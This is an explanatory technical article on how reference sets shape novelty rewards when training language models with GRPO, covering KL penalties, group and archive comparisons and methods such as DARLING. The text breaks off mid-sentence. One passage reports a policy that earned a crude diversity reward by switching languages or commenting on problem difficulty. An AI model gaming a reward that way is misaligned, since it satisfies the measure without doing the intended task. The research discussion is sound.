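# What to measure novelty against when training language models

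## What a novelty reward is and why it needs something to compare with

A novelty reward is a score that a language model earns during training for producing text unlike some other text. Developers use it because language models repeat themselves. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) shows five names that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave for a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains: Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight people answering the same request wrote Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Newer models still repeat themselves. For *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.8 meaningfully different answers per prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5.

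A designer who rewards a model for novel responses must choose which texts the responses should differ from. These texts are the reference set. They might be the model's other answers to the same prompt, its answers from last week, or stories by human writers. The same response can score high against one of these sets and low against another.

### How a reward changes a model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and generating text means sampling from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. At each training step, the trainer picks some prompts, samples several responses to each from the current policy, and gives every response a number, its reward. The trainer then updates the model's weights to make high-reward responses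 more likely and low-reward responses less likely. The responses to one prompt in one step form a group, and all the groups in a step form a batch.

Much of the work on novelty rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average as the expectation. Write μ for the mean of the rewards in a group and σ for their standard deviation. A response with reward rᵢ then has the advantage

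$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. Suppose four stories receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. If the four stories had earned 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, their advantages would not have changed, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. This matters especially for novelty rewards, since distances between texts nearly always differ a little, and the division turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that rewards answers that differ from the rest of their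 group, and leaves the division out because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. But for problems with right and wrong answers, Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that leaving it out gives less weight to hard questions the policy almost always gets wrong, though the policy may learn the most from its rare correct answers to them.

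### Why post-training narrows what a model writes

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text from a very large corpus. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference optimisation (raising the probability of answers that raters preferred) and reinforcement learning. The model loses much of its variety in the process. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a model family with public intermediate versions. Averaged over 15 tasks, the finished reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity of meaning and the finished instruction-following model kept 34%. The reasoning model lost most of it during supervised fine-tuning, which used example answers from only two teacher models. The instruction-following model lost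 a good part during preference optimisation. Vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so, which means the models were expressing the same content in different words.

Human raters are part of the cause. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had been rated equally correct. Raters still tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability. When many answers are equally good, as with stories, this preference for the familiar decides between them, and training concentrates on the most typical answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

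Not all of the lost variety is worth recovering. On a story-writing task, the post-trained Olmo models' effective number of distinct stories was 63% lower than the base model's, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A novelty reward has to recover variety without giving up that gain.

### The general form of the reward

Distance alone cannot be the reward, because a string of random characters is far from every story ever written. Turning up the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, runs into the same trouble: according to research that *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews, a higher temperature goes only weakly with judged novelty and more strongly with incoherence. Novelty rewards therefore combine distance with a score for quality. In the common multiplicative form,

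$$r(x,y) = Q(x,y)\cdot D(y,R)$$

where Q says how good response y is as an answer to prompt x, R is the reference set, and D says how far y lies from the texts in R. Q usually comes from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict human preferences. D often comes from embedding distance: a separate model turns each text into a vector, and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so that texts whose vectors point the same way are at distance zero.

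Multiplying quality by novelty gives no reward to gibberish, however strange, or to a polished copy of a text in R. With a sum, a response could make up for a low score on one with a high score on the other. Li and colleagues give a more practical reason for multiplying. Quality and diversity scores come on different scales, so if they are added, the policy may end up optimizing for whichever is larger.

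*Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier work which found that a model judging creative writing favoured typical AI style over less predictable human writing. If the quality score Q comes from such a judge, it pulls the policy back towards the text that D pushes it away from.

GRPO also needs the reward to differ within a group, because it subtracts the group's mean. If eight equally good stories all lie 0.4 from the reference set R, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The policy then gets no push to move further from R, even if 0.4 is less than the designer wanted.

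### Average distance or nearest neighbour

A reference set usually holds many texts, so D has to combine many distances into one number. The two obvious choices are the mean distance and the smallest, which is the distance to the nearest neighbour. These can give very different results. For example, suppose a reference set contains four stories about a girl and her dog. Three feature a golden retriever in the woods, and the fourth features a sheepdog in a lighthouse. Response A nearly copies the lighthouse story, while Response B is a new story that moderately resembles all four.

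| | Three retriever stories | Lighthouse story | Mean distance | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.60 each | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Response B | 0.30 each | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The near-copy wins by a wide margin under mean distance but scores almost nothing under nearest-neighbour distance. A policy trained on mean distance can therefore get reward by imitating the most unusual text in R, and this risk grows as R becomes more varied. When the texts in R are all much alike, the two measures mostly agree, and the mean has the advantage that a single stray text cannot determine the score.

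Albalak and colleagues trained on the mean distance to eight earlier responses and evaluated on the distance to the nearest of 64, which is a stricter test. Adding texts to the set R can lower a response's nearest-neighbour distance but never raise it, so a distance of 0.3 is harder to achieve against 64 texts than against eight.

### Novel to whom?

A text is novel only in comparison with earlier texts, so measuring novelty requires a record of them. The writer Gwern points out in the essay *Novelty Nets* that the first sample from a model is always new, but an identical second sample is not. Gwern also notes that a finished model with fixed weights, sampled afresh each time, has no record of its earlier answers, so training cannot make it avoid them deliberately. Training can only make repeats rarer by spreading the model's probability over more answers.

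In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of human creativity. Psychological creativity means coming up with a surprising and valuable idea that is new to the person who has it. Historical creativity is the special case in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had the idea before.

Albalak and colleagues choose psychological novelty because historical novelty is nearly impossible to verify outside special cases such as open mathematical conjectures, while psychological novelty needs only a record of the model's past behaviour. This is a good practical reason. They also argue, less convincingly, that the two kinds are converging for language models, because models absorb ever more of what humanity has written. But a text can be new compared with what the model has read or with what it has written, and a record of past outputs covers only what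 it has written. A model that recites an obscure published story for the first time would look original by that record.

The candidates for R differ in whose past they record and over what period. One response to a NoveltyBench prompt, which asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, shows how much this matters. A girl called Maya struggles to calibrate a rusty kitchen scale while her dog Buddy thumps his tail. Albalak and colleagues generated the story with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a hint from a second model, a method they call creative priming. The first two cases below are hypothetical; the rest use real texts.

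- R can be the other samples for the same prompt. In a group of eight, that is the seven remaining stories. If all seven follow a golden retriever into the woods, Maya's story earns a lot. If four of them also feature a broken kitchen scale, it earns much less.
- R can be an archive of past outputs. Suppose the policy wrote kitchen-scale stories 200 steps ago and then stopped. The present group holds no trace of them, but the archive does, and Maya's story scores low.
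- R can be the model's own early outputs, fixed before training. Qwen3-8B's stories from that stage include one in which Lila's golden retriever, Max, waits by the porch for her to come home from school. Maya's story lies 0.33 from the nearest of 64 such stories. One about Lila's rain-soaked sketchbook, again with a golden retriever called Max, lies only 0.12 away.
- R can be the outputs of other models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) prints a story by Falcon3-3B-Instruct in which Emily and her golden retriever, Max, find an old map in the attic. The match with Lila's dog is weaker evidence of sameness across models than it looks, because Falcon had an earlier story about an Emily and a Max in front of it.
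- R can be human-written text. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote eight answers themselves for each of their 100 hand-picked prompts, this one among them, and Maya's story would have to differ from those eight.

Comparing with the group, the archive or the early outputs measures Boden's psychological kind of novelty, because all three record the maker's own past. Comparing with human text comes closer to measuring the historical kind, but only to the extent that the collection covers what people have written, and eight stories by colleagues at one institution cover little of it.

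### The comparison that training usually contains already

Before any designer adds a novelty reward, reinforcement learning of language models often includes a comparison with the model as it stood at the outset. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where π₀ is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each response than the starting model did. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part; β sets its weight. Papers call π₀ the reference model, which invites confusion with the reference set. The KL penalty works in the opposite direction from a novelty reward, because it charges the policy for moving away.

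We can calculate the strength of the pull, because the policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model writes kitchen-scale stories a tenth as often as golden-retriever stories. For the two kinds to become equally common, the kitchen-scale stories need a reward higher by β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, which makes the difference about 0.09. This calculation is only a guide to GRPO in practice, because GRPO also rescales the rewards by dividing by their standard deviation.

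A penalty for moving away from the starting model can preserve only the variety that model already has. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show this by modelling raters' taste for the familiar as an extra reward of α times the logarithm of the starting model's probability, π₀. Among equally good answers, the best policy then gives each a probability proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + α/β. If that power is 2, a story that began three times as likely as another ends up nine times as likely. Increasing β, the weight of the penalty, brings the power closer to 1 and the spread of answers closer to the starting model's own, but no wider. If the starting model writes mostly about Max, the penalty keeps the trained model writing mostly about Max.

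When R consists of the model's own early outputs, the novelty reward encourages the policy to move away from the starting model, which the KL penalty discourages. Some training recipes, such as the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, avoid this conflict by dropping the penalty. DeepSeek tried a version of GRPO that replaces π₀ with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty limits sudden movement but lets the policy drift a long way over many rounds.

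## First decide where variety should appear and what training should settle on

A model can repeat itself on a single prompt or across different prompts. Someone who asks for the same story ten times may get ten versions of one plot, and ten people who ask for different stories may all get a heroine called Maya. A novelty reward can reduce one kind of repetition without affecting the other, depending on whether the reference set R holds answers to the same prompt or to many prompts. The choice of R also affects whether training ends up favouring a policy with a single best answer per prompt, one with a steady mixture of answers, or one that keeps moving from answer to answer. A designer should decide where variety should appear and which kind of policy to aim for before considering distance measures.

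### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

In an example with four equally common prompts, the distance between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The within-prompt score is the average distance between two answers that a policy gives to the same prompt. The pooled score is the average distance between two of the policy's answers when the prompt for each is drawn independently at random.

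| | Answers | Within-prompt score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | One per prompt, different for each prompt | 0 | 0.75 |
| Policy 2 | The same four on every prompt, equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Policy 3 | Four per prompt, equally often, with no overlap between prompts | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

Each score is 1 minus the chance of drawing the same answer twice. With four equally common answers, that chance is 1/4, so the score is 0.75. Policy 3 has sixteen equally common answers in all, so its pooled score is 1 − 1/16, or 0.9375.

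A reward that compares each response with its group depends only on the within-prompt score, so it treats Policies 2 and 3 alike, even though Policy 2 ignores the prompt. Only the quality score Q can penalise Policy 2 for that. A reward that compares each response with samples pooled over prompts treats Policies 1 and 2 alike, although a user who gives Policy 1 the same request ten times gets the same answer ten times.

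Measuring novelty against a fixed reference set can miss both kinds of repetition. Suppose R holds one old answer that none of the three policies gives any more. All three then get the full distance of 1, and so does a policy that gives a single new answer to all four prompts. Distance from a fixed set shows that the policy has moved away from that set, but it doesn't measure whether the policy's answers differ from each other.

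An archive's scope depends on how the designer files the outputs. A response competes only with earlier answers to the same prompt if the archive keeps a separate record for each prompt, and with earlier answers to all prompts if it keeps a single record.

Pooling also weakens the incentive for variety. Policy 3 produces four times as many different answers as Policy 1, but its pooled score is less than 0.19 higher because Policy 1's score is already close to the maximum of 1. The problem is worse with real text. A bedtime story and an answer to a tax question have little in common whatever the policy does, so the average distance between answers to different prompts starts high and has little room to rise. Nearest-neighbour distance is less affected because it depends only on the closest text.

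Entropy keeps the two kinds of variety apart. Write X for the prompt and Y for the response. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the response before seeing anything; four equally likely answers make 2 bits and sixteen make 4. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y\mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

The variety of all responses equals the variety that remains once we know the prompt plus the information the prompt gives about the response. The sum is 2 = 0 + 2 for Policy 1, 2 = 2 + 0 for Policy 2, and 4 = 2 + 2 for Policy 3. A reward for H(Y) alone increases by the same amount whichever of the two terms gains a bit.

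*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) applies this identity to embeddings, where answers can be more or less alike rather than only the same or different. It splits the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct outputs from the similarities between them, into a part from the model and a part from the prompts. The parts multiply because entropies add and effective numbers are exponentials of entropies. For the three policies, the products are 4 = 1 × 4, 4 = 4 × 1 and 16 = 4 × 4.

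The paper shows why the split matters with two sets of dog and bird pictures from OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 3. One set shows many breeds, generated from similar prompts. The other shows the same dog and the same bird in many different scenes, because the prompts asked for different scenes. The ordinary Vendi score rates the second set as more diverse, while the score that accounts for prompts rates the first as more diverse.

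Which kind of variety to reward depends on the use. For questions with one right answer each, we want Policy 1. With character names, the problem is repetition across prompts, which shows only over many stories, since one heroine called Maya is fine. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) therefore keeps one running count of names over a whole collection of stories in English, Spanish, French and German, so that a name overused in one language counts as overused in the others.

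Training can reduce both kinds of variety at once. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study of summarisation in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both within prompts and across them. Training on some prompts can also affect variety on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a policy concentrates its answers on questions it has solved, it also becomes less varied on questions it hasn't solved.

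### One best answer or a steady mixture

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A with quality 1.0 and B with quality 0.9, and both lie at distance 1 from a fixed reference set. Under the multiplicative reward A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.9, today and at every later step. If the policy gives A with probability p, its expected reward is

$$J(p) = 1.0\,p + 0.9\,(1-p) = 0.9 + 0.1\,p$$

This is linear in p and highest at p = 1, so the best policy gives A every time, however new both answers are. The same holds for any number of answers. When novelty is measured against a fixed set, each response has a fixed reward. The expected reward is a weighted average of these rewards, so no policy can do better than always giving the answer with the highest reward.

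If A and B earned exactly equal rewards, every mixture of them would have the same expected reward. Training would still tend towards whichever answer began more probable, because it samples and reinforces that one more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on similar grounds that collapse follows from maximising expected reward, and that researchers have put too much of the blame on poor exploration or weak regularisation.

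A KL penalty changes the optimum because it makes the objective nonlinear. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives a balance condition for the new optimum, which is that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Otherwise, the policy could gain by moving probability from a response with a low value to one with a high value. This condition gives the factor exp(r/β) that multiplies each starting probability. If A and B began equally likely, a β of 0.04 gives a split of about 92/8, and β must rise to 1 to bring the split to 52.5/47.5.

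This way of keeping a mixture has two weaknesses. First, the mixture may be narrow, because answers with equal rewards only keep their starting proportions. Second, when β is small, the reward determines almost everything. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the targets tend to be concentrated when rewards are equal or β is small, and both conditions are common in practice.

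The other weakness is that the penalty preserves bad answers as well as good ones. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to entropy terms, which work like a KL penalty towards a model that gives all answers equal probability. If the example had a third answer with reward 0, and the starting model gave all three equal probability, the best policy with a β of 1 would give the third answer 16% of the time.

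Comparing responses with their groupmates makes a mixture worthwhile for a different reason. Let each response earn its quality plus λ times the share of its groupmates that gave a different answer. We can also read this as a penalty for collisions, because a response loses λ whenever all its groupmates repeat it. The expected reward is now

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,Q(y) + \lambda\Big(1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^2\Big)$$

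The sum of squares is the chance that two samples are the same. The objective subtracts this sum, so it is concave (it curves downwards), and a mixture of answers can score higher than any one answer alone. With λ = 1 and the two answers A and B, J(p) = 0.9 + 0.1p + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.525. The best policy therefore gives A 52.5% of the time and B 47.5%, and it scores 1.45, while a policy that always gives A scores 1.0.

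Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the general solution in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Each answer gets probability (Q(y) − ν)/2λ, or zero if that is negative, where ν is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The worthless third answer now gets 1.7% instead of 16%. It still gets some probability because this bonus is added to quality, and so rewards an answer for being different even when it is bad.

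The best policy depends heavily on the bonus's weight, λ. At λ = 0.1, the best split between A and B is 75/25, and at 0.05 or below, the best policy is again A alone. These are the optima of the objective itself, but GRPO settles on a different policy because subtracting the group's mean cancels part of the bonus.

If all embedding vectors have length one, the expected distance between two samples is one minus the squared length of the mean vector, which is also concave in the probabilities. But multiplying quality by distance may make the objective non-concave, and quality can stop affecting the best mixture. With only two answers, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the multiplicative objective is p(1 − p) times the sum of their qualities, so the best split is 50/50 whatever those qualities are. Even if B's quality were 0.1, an even split would score higher than always giving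 A, although half the output would be poor.

GX-Chen and colleagues object more broadly that diversity bonuses can rank a varied policy with low rewards above a less varied one with high rewards. They instead draw the reward function at random from several and score a set of responses by the best one under that function, without measuring how much the responses differ. If the reward functions are equally likely and each accepts a different single answer, the best policy gives all of those answers equally often. The designer has to supply the reward functions, which for open-ended writing may be no easier than choosing a reference set.

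### Variety spread over time

With an archive, the policy may never settle on a mixture of answers, even though its outputs over the course of training form one. At any single step the archive is a fixed set, so the objective is linear and one answer is best. But that answer then enters the archive and loses value.

Suppose the reward is quality plus the share of the archive that differs from the answer, and in each round the policy switches entirely to whichever answer has the higher reward. It begins with A. The archive then holds only A, so the reward is 1.0 for A and 1.9 for B, and the policy switches to B. Now the archive is half A and half B, the reward is 1.5 for A and 1.4 for B, and the policy switches back. It keeps alternating until rounds 11 and 12, when it chooses A twice in a row. In the long run the archive approaches 55% A and 45% B, where the two rewards are equal, but every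 checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) gives only one answer.

The archive ends up at 55/45 rather than the group objective's 52.5/47.5 because each response loses reward only for its own lack of novelty. In the group objective, adding one more A also lowers the bonus of every other A, which shifts the mix slightly further toward B.

Real policies move gradually, so their swings should be smaller, but researchers have seen the same pattern in simulations. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) studied agents that earn bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places. An agent that responded only to the latest estimate of its past locations kept swinging between the left and right halves of a small grid world. Such agents visit many places over the whole of training, but the policy at any one moment does not. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the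 policies from all rounds and pick one at random for each attempt.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that, for concave objectives, a designer can make the average of all the policies approach the optimum by continually updating the reward in response to what the policy has done so far. The proof does not guarantee that the last policy will approach it too. For a language model, the equivalent would be to serve several checkpoints at random, or to train a final model on the contents of the archive. A developer who releases only the last checkpoint may get none of the variety recorded in the archive.

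The behaviour a history-dependent reward favours can also depend on how long the reward runs. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of earlier sightings. In their example, a machine has a display that either stays active, showing varied symbols, or goes dark for good. Over any finite horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus keeps the display active. But the total bonus from a symbol grows only like 2√n over n sightings, so the average bonus per step falls towards zero under every policy, and no policy ranks above another by long-run average.

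### What it means for a reward to be stationary

Researchers often warn that novelty rewards are nonstationary, but they use the word in different senses. In the simplest sense, a reward is stationary if the same response gets the same score throughout training. Only a fixed reference set guarantees this, because groups and archives change as the policy does. Rewards based on groups or archives are therefore hard to interpret over time. A falling archive reward may mean that the policy has become less varied, or only that the archive has filled up.

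A score can also change from step to step while the rule behind it stays the same. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give the example of a reward that differs between odd and even steps. It looks erratic only to an agent that does not know which kind of step it is on. Similarly, bonuses based on counts change as the counts change, but they become a fixed function once the agent can observe the counts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave agents this information in mazes and other hard exploration tasks, and the agents explored better.

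An archive reward is stationary in this wider sense if we treat the archive as part of the input, but the policy normally sees only the prompt. Showing it a summary of past answers would help during training, though users would then have to supply one too, or the model would face unfamiliar input. With a group reward, the policy would need to see the other responses in the group, but it samples each response independently, so none can take the others into account.

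In the strongest sense, the question is whether some fixed reward would have led to the same policy. For a concave objective, there may be no such reward, as Zahavy and colleagues prove and *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) restates. Suppose we give answers A and B fixed scores. If the scores differ, the best policy always picks the higher-scoring answer, and if they are equal, all mixtures tie. No pair of scores therefore makes a 52.5/47.5 mixture the only optimum. Without a KL or entropy term, a designer who wants training to settle on a particular mixture needs a reward that depends on the policy.

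### Bonuses per episode or over all training

Researchers who train agents to play games faced a similar choice earlier. An agent's bonus for visiting a new place can depend on its visits within the current episode (one attempt at the game) or over all of training. The per-episode bonus resets after each attempt, much as a group reward carries nothing over between steps, while the bonus over all of training works like an archive. The parallel is loose because an episode is one long attempt that passes through many places, while a group is several separate responses.

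*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two kinds of bonus on MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. In the game MultiRoom, the agent must cross several rooms with lava walls and earns a reward only at the exit. The researchers varied how many different maps the agent met in training, and whether the bonus counted positions on the map or the text messages the game displays. The table gives the average reward over five training runs. Without any bonus, it was close to 0.

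| Game | What the bonus counts | Maps | Bonus over all training | Bonus per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| MultiRoom | positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| MultiRoom | positions | unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors | positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| KeyRoom | messages | unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| MultiRoom | messages | unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 |

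With many maps, the bonus over all training failed because visits on earlier maps used it up. Once the agent had visited the top-left corner often enough, that corner gave no bonus, even on a new map where it held the exit. The per-episode bonus failed in Corridors because it reset with every episode. An agent with time to walk down only a few corridors gets as much bonus for dead ends as for the way out, and it can get the same bonus from the same dead ends in the next episode. A bonus that counts visits across episodes shrinks in those dead ends, which leads the agent to try other corridors.

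Henaff and colleagues conclude that a bonus computed over all of training works when the valuable things stay the same from map to map, and a per-episode bonus works when they change. Whether they stay the same depends on what the bonus counts. In MultiRoom the exit moves around, so knowing which positions are valuable on one map helps little on another, and the average cosine similarity between maps in the value of each position was only 0.198. But a message that a door has opened is valuable on every map, and the similarity for messages was 0.951. Changing what the bonus counted was enough to reverse which type of bonus worked better on the same game.

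For language models, this suggests caution about using one archive for all prompts. If the policy has already put kitchen scales in many stories about dogs, it gets little novelty reward for putting one in a story about a bakery, where it might belong. Keeping a separate archive for each prompt avoids this. A shared archive makes more sense for features that are worth varying everywhere, such as character names or ways of opening a story. The evidence is indirect, though, because Henaff and colleagues measured how much reward the agents found, not how varied their final behaviour was.

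They also tried combining the two bonuses. Multiplying them gave good results in all four settings, scoring 0.83 in MultiRoom with positions and unlimited maps, 0.91 in Corridors, 0.99 in KeyRoom and 0.97 in MultiRoom with messages. The product did not always match the better single bonus. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic home interiors, it beat the bonuses over all training but fell short of the per-episode one. On a wider set of 16 MiniHack tasks, two of the three products clearly improved on the per-episode bonus alone, while adding the bonuses brought no meaningful gain. They attribute this to the bonus over all training shrinking as experience accumulates while the per-episode bonus resets every episode, so their sum soon consists almost entirely of the per-episode part.

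## Measuring against other samples for the same prompt

GRPO already samples several responses to every prompt, so the cheapest reference set for a response is the rest of its group. The designer has nothing to collect or store. One training step goes as follows:

1. Sample K responses to a prompt from the current policy. Groups of eight are common.
2. Score the quality of each response.
3. Measure the distance between every two responses in the group. Eight responses make 28 pairs.
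4. Average each response's distances to its K − 1 groupmates.
5. Combine that average with the quality score, subtract the group's mean reward, and update the policy.

The reward for a kind of story depends on how often the policy currently writes it. It shrinks as that kind becomes common, and if the policy stops writing it, the next one to appear gets a large bonus again.

### Mean distance or meaning clusters

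Albalak and colleagues define Diversified GRPO, which adapts earlier methods that trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its reward is quality times mean embedding distance:

$$r_i = Q_i\,D_i,\qquad D_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here d is the embedding distance, capped at 1. The quality term Q passes the reward model's score s through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(s+5)), which is near 0 for scores well below −5 and near 1 for scores well above it. That threshold looks low, because Gao and colleagues, who applied the same reward model to another Qwen model, centred their curve at 12.7 to suit that model's ordinary outputs. In Diversified GRPO, a score of 12.7 gives a Q within a ten-millionth of 1. The quality term therefore probably does little more than rule out very bad text, and the remaining differences between responses come from distance.

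Embedding distance is rarely zero, so two paraphrases of one story still earn something for differing. DARLING avoids this with a classifier that decides whether two responses mean the same thing, which Li and colleagues trained on human judgements of paired responses. DARLING sorts the group into clusters of equivalent responses. If the cluster of response i has nᵢ members, counting the response itself, then

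$$D_i = \frac{K-n_i}{K-1}$$

which is the share of its groupmates in other clusters. In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the two meanings of "bug". Those two get 2/3 each and the others get 1. The reward is this share times the reward model's score. Anyone copying the formula should make sure that the scores are positive, because a distinctive response with a negative score would earn less than a repeated one.

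Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table compares DARLING with GRPO trained on quality alone. AlpacaEval's win rate is judged by GPT-4o and corrected for length, and EQ-Bench rates creative writing on a chess-style scale. The last column counts distinct answers among ten samples on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
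|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | quality only | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

On the smaller model, DARLING mainly kept the variety that quality-only training removed, while on the larger one it added variety. When asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING model named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

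Quality also rose. Li and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, since a policy that tries more kinds of answer finds more good ones. Their results on competition mathematics fit this explanation. DARLING raised average pass@1 over ordinary GRPO by 3.5 percentage points on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 1.9 points on a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains in pass@128 were 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

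The result depended on details of the method. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear nowhere else in the group, the 8B model gave 3.59 distinct answers instead of 5.49. On mathematics, the policy earned this cruder reward by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation lowered the count about as much, to 3.35, even with the classifier in place.

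Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B once with DARLING and once with Diversified GRPO. The original model gave 18.1 distinct answers in 64 samples, with a judged quality of 90.5 out of 100. DARLING raised these figures to 20.5 and 93.6, while Diversified GRPO raised the number of distinct answers to 37.1 but lowered quality to 87.5. Diversified GRPO also made the model terse. When asked what a time traveller notices first on arrival, it wrote one line about neon and advertisements, while the original model wrote a full paragraph.

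A designer can also choose which features should vary. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) uses a judge model to label each story's genre, style and tone, and rewards groups of stories that spread evenly over the labels. It also rewards names that few other stories in the group contain. Stories earn these bonuses only if their quality passes a threshold. The method did more than 9% better than alternative approaches, averaged over the paper's diversity measures.

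For mathematics, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, reward solutions whose formulas or wording differ from the rest of the group. They give this bonus only to correct solutions, so a wrong answer gets no extra reward for being different. The bonus is equivalent to adding each finished solution's diversity to its reward, so the more unusual of two correct solutions gets a higher reward. A policy that always gives the less unusual one is therefore no longer optimal, though it was before the bonus was added. This contradicts their argument that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

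### How subtracting the group's mean changes the goal

If a response's reward depends only on the response itself, subtracting the group's mean reward reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update, because the other rewards carry no information about that response. That reasoning fails when the reward depends on the group. An unusual story increases its groupmates' average distances as well as its own, which raises the group's mean reward. GRPO then subtracts this higher mean from the unusual story's reward.

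Gao and colleagues work out the consequences with two quantities. A response's own value is the reward it can expect, averaged over the groupmates it might have. Its externality is the total reward its groupmates can expect, given that it is in the group:

$$\text{own}(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_i \,\big|\, y_i=y\,\big],\qquad \text{ext}(y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sum_{j\neq i} r_j \,\Big|\, y_i=y\,\Big]$$

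To maximise the average reward of the group, training should favour responses for which own(y) + ext(y) is high, because both parts count towards the average. GRPO uses a different sum. A response's reward minus the group's mean is, up to a constant factor, its reward minus the average reward of its K − 1 groupmates. The expected value of that average is ext(y)/(K − 1). GRPO therefore favours responses for which

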